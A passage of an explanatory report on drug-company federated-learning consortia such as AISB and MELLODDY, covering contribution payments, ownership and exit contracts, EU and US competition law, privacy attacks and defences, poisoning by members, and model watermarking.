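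Even when the benefits are unequal, giving every member equal access may cost less than correcting the inequality. The members need no contribution scores or extra training runs, and don't have to agree on a test set to settle payments. They also have less reason to cheat. Zheng and colleagues assume that a company's reward rises with its own score and falls as the others' scores rise, which gives it a motive to inflate its score. It loses that motive if everyone gets the same model regardless of score. A company could still supply its worst data or sabotage its rivals, so the consortium would need minimum standards and checks.

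A company may also accept a smaller benefit from one project if it expects a larger one from the next. For example, the company with the best protein structures may have few measurements of how the body breaks down drugs. If the members expect to train several models together, their gains may even out without any payments.

If one company clearly contributes more than the others, the members can combine equal access with a single payment agreed before training. In the example, B and C would pay A a fixed sum between 1 and 3.6 points, and A would commit to supplying a specified dataset. Because the sum would not depend on a later score, no company could increase its payment by manipulating that score. But the companies would have to estimate the value of A's data before seeing the model, and A would have reason to exaggerate it.

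## Contracts, ownership and competition law

If B and C agree to pay A for a dataset, their contract has to define the dataset and settle who may use the model, who owns discoveries made with it and what happens when a company leaves. Companies rarely publish such contracts. The AISB Network's website outlines the network's terms, and Goodwin, a law firm that advises on these deals, analyses TuneLab and similar arrangements in *Proprietary Data and Specialist AI* (2026). Competition law also limits what rivals may agree to, even when the terms suit all of them.

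### Joining a project and choosing what to train

The AISB Network now has nine members, and each decides which projects to join. Apheris says each project brings together the companies whose scientific priorities it matches. A company can therefore stay out of a project that would mainly help its closest rival.

Apheris reports that the five companies in the first project set quality thresholds and agreed how each would set aside test data without comparing its files with the others'. They settled difficult cases during trial runs.

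A contract can turn such standards into obligations. A might promise at least 4,000 structures above a stated quality, none of them already public, and allow an auditor to inspect a random sample. That would stop A from sending its worst data but wouldn't guarantee the data is useful, since a company such as B could meet the same standard with structures that duplicate C's.

A company that joins a project doesn't give the other members unrestricted use of its data. In the AISB Network, each company's data custodians set policies on which computations may use its data, for training or for testing. This protection is sensible, but it could clash with a payment scheme, because a company that expects a low contribution score could refuse the test that would produce it. If B and C have paid A in advance, they need to know which computations A can't refuse, so the contract should list them.

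### Who owns the weights

Research contracts usually distinguish what each party brings to a project (background) from what the parties create during it (foreground), and AISB's contracts do too. In its first project, each company's private structures were background. The improved model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, belong to the companies that took part.

Joint ownership doesn't settle what one owner may do alone. In the running example, A, B and C would each lose 3.6 points if the model were sold to a fourth drug company. If B could sell a copy on its own for 8 points, B would gain 4.4 points overall, while A and C would get nothing to offset their losses. The members should therefore require everyone's consent for a sale to a competitor. Requiring it for every sale would let one company block a harmless licence to a university, so a majority vote might be enough for licences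 of that kind.

Later improvements are harder to divide. Suppose B continues training the joint model on data it never contributed to the project. Nobody can separate the new weights into a jointly owned part and a part that belongs to B. Requiring B to share its version gives it less reason to make one, but without that requirement, the next joint project may have to start from an older and weaker model.

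In TuneLab, the equivalent question is who owns the improvements that biotechs' data makes to the models. Goodwin also asks what rights a biotech keeps if someone can trace its influence on a model, and concludes that "there are no established answers." A contribution score might strengthen a biotech's claim to such rights, because it documents that influence. A consortium that calculates scores should therefore state whether the scores create any rights in the model or only a right to payment.

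### Discoveries made with the model

Goodwin notes that the most valuable property is often the drug candidates and biological targets that companies later find with a model. If B designed a successful drug with the joint model, and A's unpublished structures had made the crucial prediction accurate, neither company would be likely to know that A's data had helped.

Letting each company keep its own discoveries is much simpler than giving every contributor a share of the income from drugs that the model helped design. If a company's four partners could each claim 1% of sales, it would owe 4% on every such drug. It would also have to record for years which predictions had influenced which molecules. The consortium can instead settle any payment for unequal data contributions at the start.

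Even then, B needs permission to use what the model produces. According to Goodwin, recipients usually ask for a broad "unblocking license", which lets them use a model's outputs without infringing the model owner's rights. The scope of this licence is among the most contested points in these deals. In a consortium, a very broad licence could let B develop a molecule that A had already patented, merely because the joint model suggested it. A would probably accept a narrower licence that covered the model but not the members' patents on molecules.

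### Warranties and liability

Because no company can inspect another's records, each has to rely on warranties, which are contractual promises that certain facts are true. The most important warranty is that the supplier may lawfully use its data for joint training. A company may hold data without that right, for example if it obtained some structures through a university partnership whose contract allows only internal research, or acquired them when it bought another company.

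Goodwin warns that a model may compromise a user's drug-development decisions and regulatory submissions if it learned from data that the model's owner had no right to use. In joint training, one company's mistake could affect every member.

If one of the five AISB companies discovered that it had no right to use 200 of its structures, the team could repeat the training without them. The original run used 80 processors for close to a month, or up to 57,600 processor-hours. Repeating it would cost about $230,000 at an assumed $4 per processor-hour. Claims over drug projects that had already relied on the model could be far larger.

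A company that expects a modest benefit from joint training is unlikely to accept unlimited liability. A reasonable compromise might cap liability for honest mistakes at the cost of repairing the model, and set a much higher cap, or no cap, for deliberate deception.

### When a member leaves

Data-sharing contracts often require the recipient to delete the files when the arrangement ends. Goodwin points out that deleting the files does not undo training, because the data's influence persists in the model's weights. In federated learning, a deletion clause achieves even less, since the other companies never received the files.

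Under the simplest exit rule, a departing company withdraws its data only from later training runs. It keeps the current model, as do the other companies, but gets no new versions.

A company might instead demand the right to have its data's influence removed from the model. In the running example, removing A's data would reduce the model's value from 9 points to 4, so A could wait until B and C depended on the model and then threaten to leave unless they paid more. B could make no such threat while C remained, because B's and C's data overlap. The members therefore have good reason to make permission to use the trained weights irrevocable, except when the data was unlawful to use from the start.

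If an outside competitor buys B, it could obtain the joint model without contributing anything. The contract can require the buyer to delete B's copy or to meet the same entry conditions as any new member.

A biotech leaving TuneLab is in a weaker position than a member leaving AISB, because Lilly owns the models. Goodwin advises companies that supply training data to negotiate both what the model's owner may do with the improved platform and what happens to the original data. For example, a biotech could ask to keep using the latest version for a fixed period after it leaves.

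### Removing data from a trained model

The most reliable way to remove a company's influence from a model is to retrain it without that company's data, starting from a version that predates the company's participation. For AISB's first model, that would mean returning to the public OpenFold3 and repeating the training run with the other four companies. At the same assumed price, the computing would cost about $184,000.

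To retrain the model, four companies would have to reserve their machines for the same month, prepare the same data again and replace every copy of the old model, which is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing. They would also have to retrain any model they had built from the old one.

Approximate unlearning is meant to avoid this by adjusting the finished weights until the model behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on the data. One simple approach rebuilds the model from stored updates, as GTG-Shapley does, but leaves out those from the departing company.

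The earlier example of X and Y shows why this is only approximate. The shared parameter started at 2.0, and local training moved it to 2.4 at X and 1.6 at Y. Suppose each company moves the parameter halfway towards the value that best suits its own data in each round, and that this value is 2.8 for X and 1.2 for Y. The weighted average is 2.2 after one round and 2.3 after two.

If X then leaves, the server can go back to 2.0 and apply only Y's two updates, −0.4 and −0.5, at full weight, which gives 1.1. But if Y had trained alone from the start, the parameter would have reached 1.4. The results differ because Y's second update started from 2.2, a value that X had helped to set. Secure aggregation would also rule this method out.

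If a departing member's data were removed from a large model, the remaining members would struggle to prove that the removal had worked, because finding the correct result would require retraining the model without that data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) write in *FlexOlmo* that developers have limited ability to remove the effects of particular data after training. Their model is therefore designed to keep each owner's contribution separate from the start.

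### FlexOlmo: a removable module for each owner

FlexOlmo is a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, and several universities. It is a mixture of experts, a network in which a component called a router chooses which of several modules, the experts, should process each piece of text. Normally, all the experts and the router train together on all the data. In FlexOlmo, each data owner trains its own expert separately:

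1. Everyone starts with the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters.
2. The owner copies part of each layer of that model to create a new expert. It trains the copy on its own data, with the original expert working beside it but unable to change.
3. The owner also produces a list of numbers that describes its kind of text. The list starts as an average over a sample of the owner's documents, and training refines it.
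4. A coordinator places all the experts side by side and combines the lists to form the router.

If x represents a piece of text, rᵢ is owner i's list and Mᵢ its expert, then one layer computes

scoreᵢ = rᵢ · x

output = Σ pᵢ · Mᵢ(x)

The sum runs over the experts with the highest scores, and pᵢ is the weight the router derives from expert i's score. The operator can remove owner i by deleting Mᵢ and rᵢ, without changing any other expert.

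The second step lets the experts work together without their owners sharing data, because each expert learns to work with the same public expert. In a test with four experts, including the public one, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8 when Shi and colleagues left out this coordinated training.

The full version combined the public expert with seven others, trained on news, creative writing, computer code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. These datasets stood in for private ones. The model had 37 billion parameters in total and used four of its eight experts at a time. Shi and colleagues tested it on 31 tasks:

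| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 42.4 |
| Best single-subject model (mathematics) | 41.8 |
| Best earlier method of combining the models | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo | 52.4 |

Shi and colleagues report a 41% improvement over the public model, but these averages imply about 24%. That is still a large gain, especially since none of the single-subject models beat the public model on average.

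Keeping the data apart lowered performance. In the smaller test, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 51.5 but needed about twice as much computing. With the same computing as FlexOlmo and half the data, the mixture of experts scored 46.3.

When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its results on unrelated tasks hardly changed. The news test may be an easy case, however, because the full model scored only slightly higher on it than the public model (80.7 versus 76.0), which left little performance to lose.

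Owners don't have to train at the same time, which would avoid much of AISB's scheduling trouble. The design could also greatly reduce the computation needed to score contributions. With seven owners, an operator could test all 127 possible coalitions by switching experts on and off, without training new models. The resulting Shapley values would apply to this type of model, but not to one trained on all the data together.

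For a departing company, the main weakness is that removal depends on everyone who has a copy. If each member of a five-company consortium holds the whole model, the other four must all delete the departing company's expert. That expert may also reveal more of the company's data than the combined model does. Shi and colleagues could reproduce 1.6% of sampled documents from a model trained on the mathematics data, compared with 0.7% from FlexOlmo and 0.1% from a model that was not trained on them. A consortium could instead keep the only copy on one server, but members would then have to send that server the molecules they were working on.

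Deleting the expert also doesn't affect other models that have already learned from its answers. An optional final step may leave a trace too, because it adjusts the whole router using public texts that resemble each owner's private data. A consortium that wants owners to be able to withdraw as completely as possible should skip this step, which raised the average score only from 51.3 to 52.4. Drug companies would also have to show that the design works for predicting protein structures, since Shi and colleagues tested only language models.

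### Trade secrets

Companies can protect their data and the model's weights as trade secrets. The law covers information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner doesn't have to register the information, but the protection can end once it becomes public.

According to Goodwin, trade-secret law doesn't prevent reverse engineering unless a contract forbids it. If B lawfully receives the joint model and works out by testing it which molecules A has studied, A might have no trade-secret claim without a contractual ban. A consortium gives competitors their own copies of the model, so its agreement should clearly forbid attempts to recover training data.

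If any one member publishes the shared weights by mistake, they stop being secret for everyone. The members therefore have to agree on minimum security rules and on who pays if somebody breaks them. Goodwin argues that lasting agreements combine contractual bans with technology that makes extraction harder.

### What competitors may learn from each other

EU competition law prohibits agreements and coordinated conduct that restrict competition. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission identifies two main concerns about sharing information. Sharing can help competitors coordinate their behaviour, and it can put companies outside the exchange at a disadvantage.

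Sensitive information includes prices, costs, production capacity and plans to enter or leave a market. Exchanging current or future commercial strategy can be unlawful even without proof that it affected the market. The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a summary of current law for the OECD, adds that a 2024 court judgment defined strategic information broadly, to include any data that competitors don't already know and that is likely to reduce their uncertainty about each other's future conduct.

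A drug company's list of assays, which MELLODDY's members hid from one another, could fit this definition. A single measurement with no indication of its source or purpose would reveal much less.

The Commission considers older information generally less sensitive, and in some past cases it treated company data more than a year old as historical. But the right age limit depends on how long information stays useful in the industry. Drug projects can last more than a decade, so a three-year-old test result might still reveal an active project.

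The Commission recommends that participants in a data pool see only their own information and the final, aggregated information from others. An independent trustee can manage the pool under strict confidentiality rules. Federated learning with secure aggregation goes further in one respect, because even the organisation running the server sees no individual company's records or updates.

However, it does not restrict what employees tell each other. To agree on training data and tests, scientists from competing companies have to discuss the data they hold. The Commission suggests reviewing agendas in advance, keeping minutes and using clean teams. These are small groups of employees who have no role in commercial operations and must keep the information confidential. If somebody reveals sensitive information, the others should object and, if it continues, leave the meeting.

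Contribution scores could also reveal where a company's data is strong. A trustee could reduce this risk by giving each company only its own score, though the other companies would then have to trust the calculation.

Under EU competition law, an exchange of information is lawful if it is objectively necessary for a lawful joint project and proportionate to its aims. Even an exchange that restricts competition can be lawful if it brings benefits that outweigh the harm to consumers, goes no further than necessary and doesn't eliminate competition. Federated learning helps a consortium show that it shared no more than it had to. It might also make pooling raw records harder to defend, if competitors could have achieved the same result without pooling them.

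A separate EU exemption for research and development agreements applies until 30 June 2035, according to Latham & Watkins' *Revised Horizontal Regime*. Companies still have to judge how all these rules apply to a particular project. *Data transfer, data pools and data spaces* (Lundqvist, 2025) examines whether companies have received the clear guidance on data pools they asked for.

### Competitors left outside

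Federated learning doesn't solve the problem of exclusion, because outsiders can't use the joint model no matter how privately its members trained it. The Commission sees the greatest risk when the shared data is strategically important and covers much of the market, and competitors can't get access. In its 2022 *Insurance Ireland* decision, the companies sharing insurance claims data held 98% of the relevant market.

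The usual remedy is to admit others on fair, objective, transparent and non-discriminatory terms. A pool can still charge a fair fee and require new members to contribute data, so it doesn't have to accept free riders.

AISB's exclusive models are probably not a serious competition law problem yet, since other drug companies can use public models or start their own projects. That could change if most large companies joined and their model became necessary to compete. Admitting any company that meets a published fee and data requirement would then be easier to defend than letting members veto a rival. But a minimum of 4,000 private structures would exclude nearly every small biotech, so the consortium might have to let small companies pay more and contribute less data.

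If the members license their data or model to others, the EU's rules on technology licences may also apply. O'Melveny's *European Commission promotes Data Licensing and Joint Negotiations in Newly Updated Rules* (2026) explains that these rules have covered data licences since 1 May 2026. Subject to conditions, a licence is presumed lawful if the parties' combined market share is below 20% where they compete, or below 30% where they don't. A technology with no sales counts as having no market share, which could help a newly trained model qualify.

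### Uncertainty in the United States

American companies had a similar threshold until December 2024, when the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the agencies had presumed that a collaboration was lawful if its participants held no more than 20% of each affected market, except for the most serious categories of agreement. The agencies had also withdrawn health-care policy statements with a safe harbour for exchanging information, which companies in many other industries had relied on.

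The FTC and the Department of Justice opened a joint inquiry in February 2026 into replacing the guidelines. They asked specifically about sharing information and data, and accepted comments until 24 April. In July they were still working on the update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Several of the antitrust experts it consulted wanted the safe harbours back. One asked the agencies to clarify how they view competitors that share data through the same outside supplier, which is how companies work with Apheris.

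The withdrawal didn't change the underlying law, but companies can no longer cite an official market-share limit, so their lawyers have to argue from the facts of each project. The Department of Justice has also taken a strict view of information exchange. McDermott's *DOJ clarifies stance on information-sharing practices with SOI* describes a court filing in which the department argued that companies can legally count as acting together if they share information expecting competitors to do the same. Whether the exchange harms competition is a separate question.

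The department's recent warnings about new technology have focused on pricing software. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that an official told companies to know what data goes into such tools and where the results go. A model that predicts how molecules bind is very different from one that recommends prices, but a consortium that records the same information about its model will find it easier to show that its members exchanged nothing else.

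### Can a paid operator be neutral?

Apheris describes its role in the AISB Network as "neutral by design". It supplies the technology, helps companies agree on scientific aims, plans the projects, and handles contracts and approvals. Unlike Lilly, it doesn't compete with the companies it serves.

But Apheris has its own commercial interests. It benefits when companies start more projects, recruit more members and keep using its software. A may prefer a small consortium because every new member strengthens a rival, while Apheris would usually gain from another customer. Apheris also publishes the results that help attract customers.

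The operator has good reason to treat members fairly, since a company that suspects favouritism can leave. This incentive protects members less when one of them brings much more business than the others, or when they need advice on whether a project is worth doing. An operator that calculated contribution scores would also have a conflict of interest if its largest customer disputed a low score.

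As an intermediary, the operator can be liable under EU law if it knowingly helps competitors coordinate, even if it doesn't compete in their market.

The members can reduce these conflicts by paying the operator a fixed fee for running the training, deciding on new members themselves under published criteria, and appointing somebody else to check the results and calculate any payments. MELLODDY's members hired an outside firm to audit their platform. Being able to replace the operator also helps. AISB's members own their models' weights, and Apheris builds on Nvidia's open-source federated learning software, so another company could in principle take over. The new company would still have to reproduce Apheris' own software and pass every member's security checks.

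## Protecting the data and the shared model

In federated learning, a company's files stay on its own machines, but its model updates and the finished model can still reveal information about those files. Reconstruction attacks recover training records, in whole or in part. Membership inference tests whether a given record was in a model's training data, which can show rivals what a company is working on.

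### What the updates reveal

A blog post by NIST, the US standards agency, shows images that researchers recovered almost perfectly from the updates of four different AI models.

Chemical fingerprints make membership inference unusually easy. In MELLODDY's design, training on a molecule changes the weight between fingerprint position i and hidden number j by an amount proportional to

xᵢ · δⱼ

where xᵢ is the one or zero at that position and δⱼ measures how the model's error depends on hidden number j. If xᵢ is 0, the weight stays the same. An average molecule has fewer than 70 ones among the 32,000 positions, so the pattern of changed weights is close to a copy of its fingerprint.

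Pejo, Remeli and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Drug Discovery*, used this to build an attack. It concludes that some company has just trained on a compound if more than half of the weights have changed at every position where the compound's fingerprint has a one. The team, which included staff from Owkin and two of the universities in MELLODDY, divided public data among ten imaginary companies with between 256 and 68,359 molecules each. They applied the attack to the sum of all ten updates, which members can see even with secure aggregation. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

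The attack caught every compound in the current batch of training data, but its precision of 74% implies that it also flagged about 35% of those that weren't. A rival that tested 1,000 compounds, of which 10 were in the batch, would get about 355 hits, only 10 of them correct. The attack is also less accurate when companies process more molecules at once, so real training may have been harder to attack. MELLODDY's server couldn't have used it, because the extra mask hid even the sum, but any of the ten companies could have.

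Language models that several organisations fine-tune together have a similar weakness. *FISGuard* (2026) describes ProjRes, an attack that also exploits the structure of the updates. In the original tests, ProjRes distinguished data used in training from other data well for every combination of model and dataset.

### What the finished model reveals

A model also tends to respond a little differently to molecules it was trained on. An attacker can learn what this difference looks like by training an imitation of the model, called a shadow model, and comparing its responses to molecules that were and weren't in its training data. When Pejo and colleagues used this method on the finished trunk, it was right 62% of the time. It was less accurate than the attack on updates, and harder to carry out because it required molecules with known laboratory results.

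They then treated the two attacks as independent and calculated a 93% probability that at least one would work. That exaggerates the danger, since the same calculation gives a 75% chance that at least one of two coin tosses would succeed.

An attack's average accuracy can hide a leak, because the attack may do no better than guessing on most records but still reliably identify a few. Researchers therefore usually count how many training records an attack identifies while wrongly labeling almost no other records as training data, as *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) explains.

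In *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy*, Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2024) used only models' outputs to identify molecules in their training data, as a customer of an online service could. The team, which included researchers from AstraZeneca, required that no molecule be wrongly identified as training data. One model had trained on 859 molecules to predict whether a compound passes from the blood into the brain. The attack identified 23 of them, compared with 2 expected by chance. Combining it with a second attack raised the number to 53.

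Of the first 23 molecules, 21 belonged to the rarer of the two classes, which made up about a quarter of the data. The rarer class is often the more valuable one in drug discovery because it may contain the few molecules that do what a chemist wants. Nature Asia's *Privacy risks from medical AI models* (2026) reports that under-represented patient groups may similarly face a higher privacy risk.

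Krüger and colleagues found that models trained on larger datasets leaked less. With 48,837 or 137,853 training molecules, only one of the two attacks did better than chance. Models that represented each molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds leaked about two-thirds less than those using fingerprints or other formats, and were no less accurate. A consortium could therefore reduce leaks by choosing a graph-based model.

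In tests of *FPLIER* (2026), a federated method for analysing gene activity, attacks during training were almost perfect when there were far fewer records than measured features. Attacks on the released model were weaker but still well above chance. Adding public data substantially reduced both risks.

### What a change of membership reveals

MELLODDY's partners recognised that a company's departure can reveal which compounds were its own, even with secure aggregation. Pejo and colleagues simulated companies training together for 30 passes through their data, after which one company left and the others continued for another 30. The attack on updates detected one of the departing company's compounds in 26 of the first 30 passes and in none of the last 30. If the departure had made no difference, a drop that large would happen about four times in ten trillion.

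The example seems to favour the attacker, because the test compound may have contained unusual fragments. An attack that wrongly flags a third of absent compounds would probably keep flagging an ordinary one after its owner left. But unusual compounds may be the ones a company most wants to hide.

Members can make the same comparison when a company joins. In the AISB project, a company that wasn't ready for one training cycle joined the next, so members that kept the model from each cycle could compare versions with and without the newcomer.

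Contribution scores create this risk too. Leave-one-out scoring, for example, produces models trained with and without B's data. Anyone who has both can compare their outputs to look for compounds that may have been in B's data. A consortium that trains such models should release only the scores and delete the models afterwards.

### AISB's leak tests

The AISB team tried reconstruction and membership inference attacks on its model in 2026 and found no leak that an attacker could exploit, according to NetEase (网易). The researchers also argued that an attacker would need a compound's complete experimental 3D structure to confirm that it was in the training data, and so would learn almost nothing new.

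This differs from MELLODDY, where an attacker needed only a compound's chemical structure, which a chemist can draw without making the compound. But the argument is slightly overstated, because two companies may both have determined how the same published compound binds to the same protein. Each would already know the binding structure, but not that its rival had spent time and money on it.

The argument also doesn't apply to reconstruction, where the attacker doesn't need to have the structure already. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that diffusion models, which generate outputs by gradually removing noise, can reproduce training examples when sampled repeatedly. OpenFold3 generates structures this way, so the reconstruction test is probably the more important one for AISB.

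A failed attack is more reassuring when the attack was a strong one. Pejo and colleagues argue that membership inference extracts the least information of any attack, a single yes or no, so if it fails, more ambitious attacks will probably fail too. This is reasonable if the testers used the strongest methods available, but *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that the standard shadow-model attack substantially underestimates leaks. Krüger and colleagues' second attack also found molecules that their first had missed.

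The number of records tested also matters. If the testers tried 300 randomly chosen training structures and identified none, the share an attacker could identify might still be as high as 1%, or about 200 of AISB's 20,167. The result also applies only to the version of the model they tested, so each new training cycle needs a new test. Apheris says on its website that attack tests confirm that its models don't leak sensitive information, but failed attacks can only make that more likely.

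### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on which attacks somebody has tried. A training method K has this property if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

In other words, including a record can't make any outcome much more likely than it would have been without it. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a compound was in the data. If ε is 1, seeing the model can raise that to 73% at most. If ε is 10, it could rise to 99.995%. (Practical versions also allow a very small probability, δ, that the guarantee fails.)

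The software limits how much any single record can change the model in each training step and then adds random noise. The noise hides individual records, but it also hides some of what the model is supposed to learn.

NIST organised a contest in 2025 to test this protection. Four simulated participants trained models to predict the colour of soybean seed coats from 125,767 gene variants, and the attackers tried to work out who had trained on each of 73 records. They played the role of a dishonest server that was colluding with one participant. The entry with the best results at the first two privacy levels combined seven attack models, as its developer describes in de Carvalho Bertoli (2026), *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*. A separate simulation measured how accurate the joint model would be at each level:

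| Privacy level | Attack accuracy | Joint model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 53% | about 93% |
| Weak (ε = 200) | 38% | 80–85% |
| Strong (ε = 10) | 25% | 16–47% |

Random guessing would give about 26% for the attack and 25% for the joint model. So the strong setting stopped the attack but left the model nearly useless, while the weak setting kept most of the accuracy but may still have leaked some records. The formal guarantee is meaningless at ε = 200, because e²⁰⁰ has 87 digits. Whatever protection the weak setting gave came from the noise disrupting this particular attack.

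The contest also showed that one failed attack does not prove that training records are safe. At the weak setting, a simpler attack identified none of one participant's 13 training records when it could make at most one false accusation in 103, but the combined attack identified 4.

These results probably exaggerate both the privacy risk and the loss of performance from added noise for a drug consortium. Each soybean participant had far fewer records than gene variants and trained for 100 passes, which encourages a model to memorise, and the attackers could query each participant's own model. Small datasets also suffer more from added noise. But when Pejo and colleagues added noise to a model of the MELLODDY type, trained on 295,750 public compounds, protecting the data again reduced performance too much. Enough noise for an ε of 7.3 made the model useless, and a small amount that slightly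 improved its performance on new data gave an ε of 184,365.

That version protected single records. To keep a comparison of the models before and after a company leaves from revealing its data, the guarantee has to cover the company's whole dataset. The model must then be almost the same whether or not that company takes part. In a consortium of five, such a model would learn little from any of them, and every company's leave-one-out score would be close to zero.

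Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), a US government laboratory, and at a partner laboratory have tried to reduce the accuracy lost to privacy noise with a method called GDPFed. It groups participants by how much privacy they need, so that one cautious member doesn't force everyone to add the same amount of noise. An extended version also removes unimportant parameters, which would otherwise accumulate noise. ORNL reports that it was consistently more accurate than existing methods with the same privacy guarantees. Grouping helps most when participants' needs differ, as they might between a university and a hospital. Competing drug companies probably all want strong protection, so it would help them less.

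A consortium that fine-tunes a public model also risks overlap between the model's original training data and its own private data. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* that this overlap can undermine differential privacy.

Pejo and colleagues had more success with less demanding measures. When participants left out changes below a small threshold, the accuracy of the attack on updates fell from 82% to 50%, no better than guessing, and that of the attack on the finished trunk fell from 62% to 54%. The model's accuracy rose slightly, from 71% to 73%. But the attack on updates detects weights that have changed, so removing small changes was bound to disrupt it. An attacker who knew about the threshold might adapt.

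### Members who corrupt the model

The attackers described so far follow the training procedure and only study the results. A member can also poison the model, which means damaging it by training on false data or sending a made-up update. Unlike the members who manipulated scores for money, a poisoner wants the model to fail. The poisoner might make the model worse in general or plant a specific error, such as wrong predictions for one family of proteins.

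Pejo and colleagues left poisoning out of their study because corrupting the data harms the attacker's own results more than anyone else's. This is a good reason to think a company that needs the joint model won't crudely sabotage it, but a weaker one if the planted error affects an area where the saboteur has no projects. A MELLODDY member could also use its own model wherever the joint one was worse.

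Honest mistakes may well be a bigger risk than sabotage. If one company recorded its measurements in micromolar units and the others used nanomolar, its figures would be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

Robust averaging limits the damage by replacing the average with a rule that extreme values can't dominate. Suppose four companies send changes of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 for one parameter, and a saboteur sends 50. The average is 10.32, but the median is 0.4. A trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, gives 0.43. With five companies, the median can withstand at most two saboteurs.

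The median works poorly when honest companies hold different kinds of data. Suppose A's molecules are unlike the others', so A sends a change of 0.9 for one parameter while B and C each send 0.1. The average is 0.37, but the median is 0.1, the same as if A had also sent 0.1. Yet in the running example, A's data was the most valuable. Judging by the updates alone, a company with unusual data can look the same as one trying to sabotage the model.

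Secure aggregation rules out these methods in their usual form, because the server can't compute a median without the individual updates. In the earlier example, the server could compute only the sum of the updates from X, Y and Z, which was 12. If Z had sent 1,000 instead of 4, the sum would have been 1,008. The server might detect that something was wrong but couldn't identify who was responsible.

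The members can test each new version of the model on their own held-out data and go back to the previous version if the new one performs worse. To find which company's contribution caused the decline, they could leave out one company at a time, but that would create the comparisons that reveal which company a compound came from.

Cryptographic proofs partly solve this problem by letting a company prove that its update is within an agreed limit without revealing the update. A limit of 10 would have stopped Z's 1,000, but not a small, carefully chosen change repeated over many rounds.

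### From approving the software to tracing a leaked copy

As a first safeguard in the AISB project, each company's security staff vetted and approved Apheris' software before installing it. The system used only outgoing connections, so nobody outside could open a connection into a company's network.

Data custodians approve the computations that use their data, but checking each one separately isn't always enough, because results that are harmless on their own can reveal something when combined. If a company reports a model's accuracy on 100 molecules and then on 99 of them, anyone can work out whether the model was right about the missing one. Custodians therefore need to consider earlier requests as well as the current one.

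During training, secure hardware could confirm that every company is running the approved program. It could also reduce the conflict between privacy and protection from sabotage, because a secure processor could receive the individual updates, calculate their median and release only the result. However, researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips. The hardware also can't verify that a company's measurements are true, or stop the finished model from leaking.

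Logs help settle disputes. Besides recording who ran which program, each company can log a cryptographic hash of its dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file. An auditor can later check the files against the hash without the company having to show them to its competitors. If the training program calculated the hash itself, this check would expose a company that switched datasets between training and scoring, but not one whose data was wrong from the start.

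An outside audit, like the one MELLODDY's members commissioned, can check whether these safeguards work. Apheris offers compliance and audit reports through an online Trust Center. A contest like NIST's would probably reveal more about leaks in a model than a review of software and procedures, because the attackers want to succeed and someone else scores their attempts. AISB's members could hold one without risking their secrets by training a similar model on structures they were willing to publish.

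Once members have their copies of the model, watermarks can help trace leaks. ORNL's TraMark puts a different hidden mark in a small, isolated part of each copy. If a copy leaks, the owner can query it to identify which member's copy it is, even if it is available only as an online service. ORNL reports near-perfect tracing across a range of datasets and attacks, with no loss of accuracy, though the announcement includes no figures.

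TraMark adds the marks on the server, which would conflict with MELLODDY's practice of hiding the model from the server. Two members who compared their copies might also find the parts that differ and try to remove the marks. A mark shows whose copy leaked, but not whether an employee sold it or a hacker stole it. The contract's rules on who pays for a leak should therefore also cover leaks that aren't the member's fault.

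### Limits on use

A member with a legitimate copy of the model could also misuse it. For example, a drug-discovery model that predicts toxicity is meant to help chemists avoid dangerous molecules, but someone could use it to look for them.

One safeguard is to leave hazardous data out of training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this on openly available protein models in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) and found that filtering was effective and selective, but that further training could undo it. This is a serious weakness for a consortium, whose members have private data and the expertise to continue training. But a consortium doesn't have to publish its model, so the measures that protect its trade secrets also keep the model away from most people who might misuse it.

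Apheris' public outline of AISB's terms covers data, computations and ownership, but lists no limits on how members may use the models. MELLODDY's companies were free to use any predictions the project produced. Their private contracts may be stricter, and laws on chemical and biological weapons apply in any case. Limits on use matter most when a model passes to someone outside the original group, through a licence or a takeover. The members could ban harmful uses in their agreement and require every later recipient to accept the same ban.

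## What this means for licensing training data

A developer that licenses songs, books or news articles to train a generative model also has to settle what each contribution is worth. But it may use works from thousands or millions of owners, who get money rather than a copy of the model. A drug consortium has perhaps five or ten members, and each member gets a copy.

One part of the problem becomes easier, because royalties are a fixed sum of the kind that the Shapley value divides.

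Owners of published work have less control over what they sell than owners of private data. A drug company can keep unpublished test results on its own machines, but anyone can copy a published song, so its owner must rely on the law to withhold it. If courts decide that training needs no permission, developers will pay mainly for convenience, quality and access to unpublished material.

The model may also compete with the people whose work trained it. Music Business Worldwide's *Sweden's STIM has launched the 'world's first AI license for music'* cites a projection that AI could take 24% of music creators' revenues by 2028. The projection comes from CISAC, a confederation of authors' societies that represents those creators, and *Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026), an article from the American law firm Venable, warns against treating such studies as definitive forecasts. In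 the A, B and C example, A's better model partly offset the harm from stronger rivals, but a songwriter gets no model, so the fee has to cover the whole loss.

### Flat fees and a settlement that is not a price

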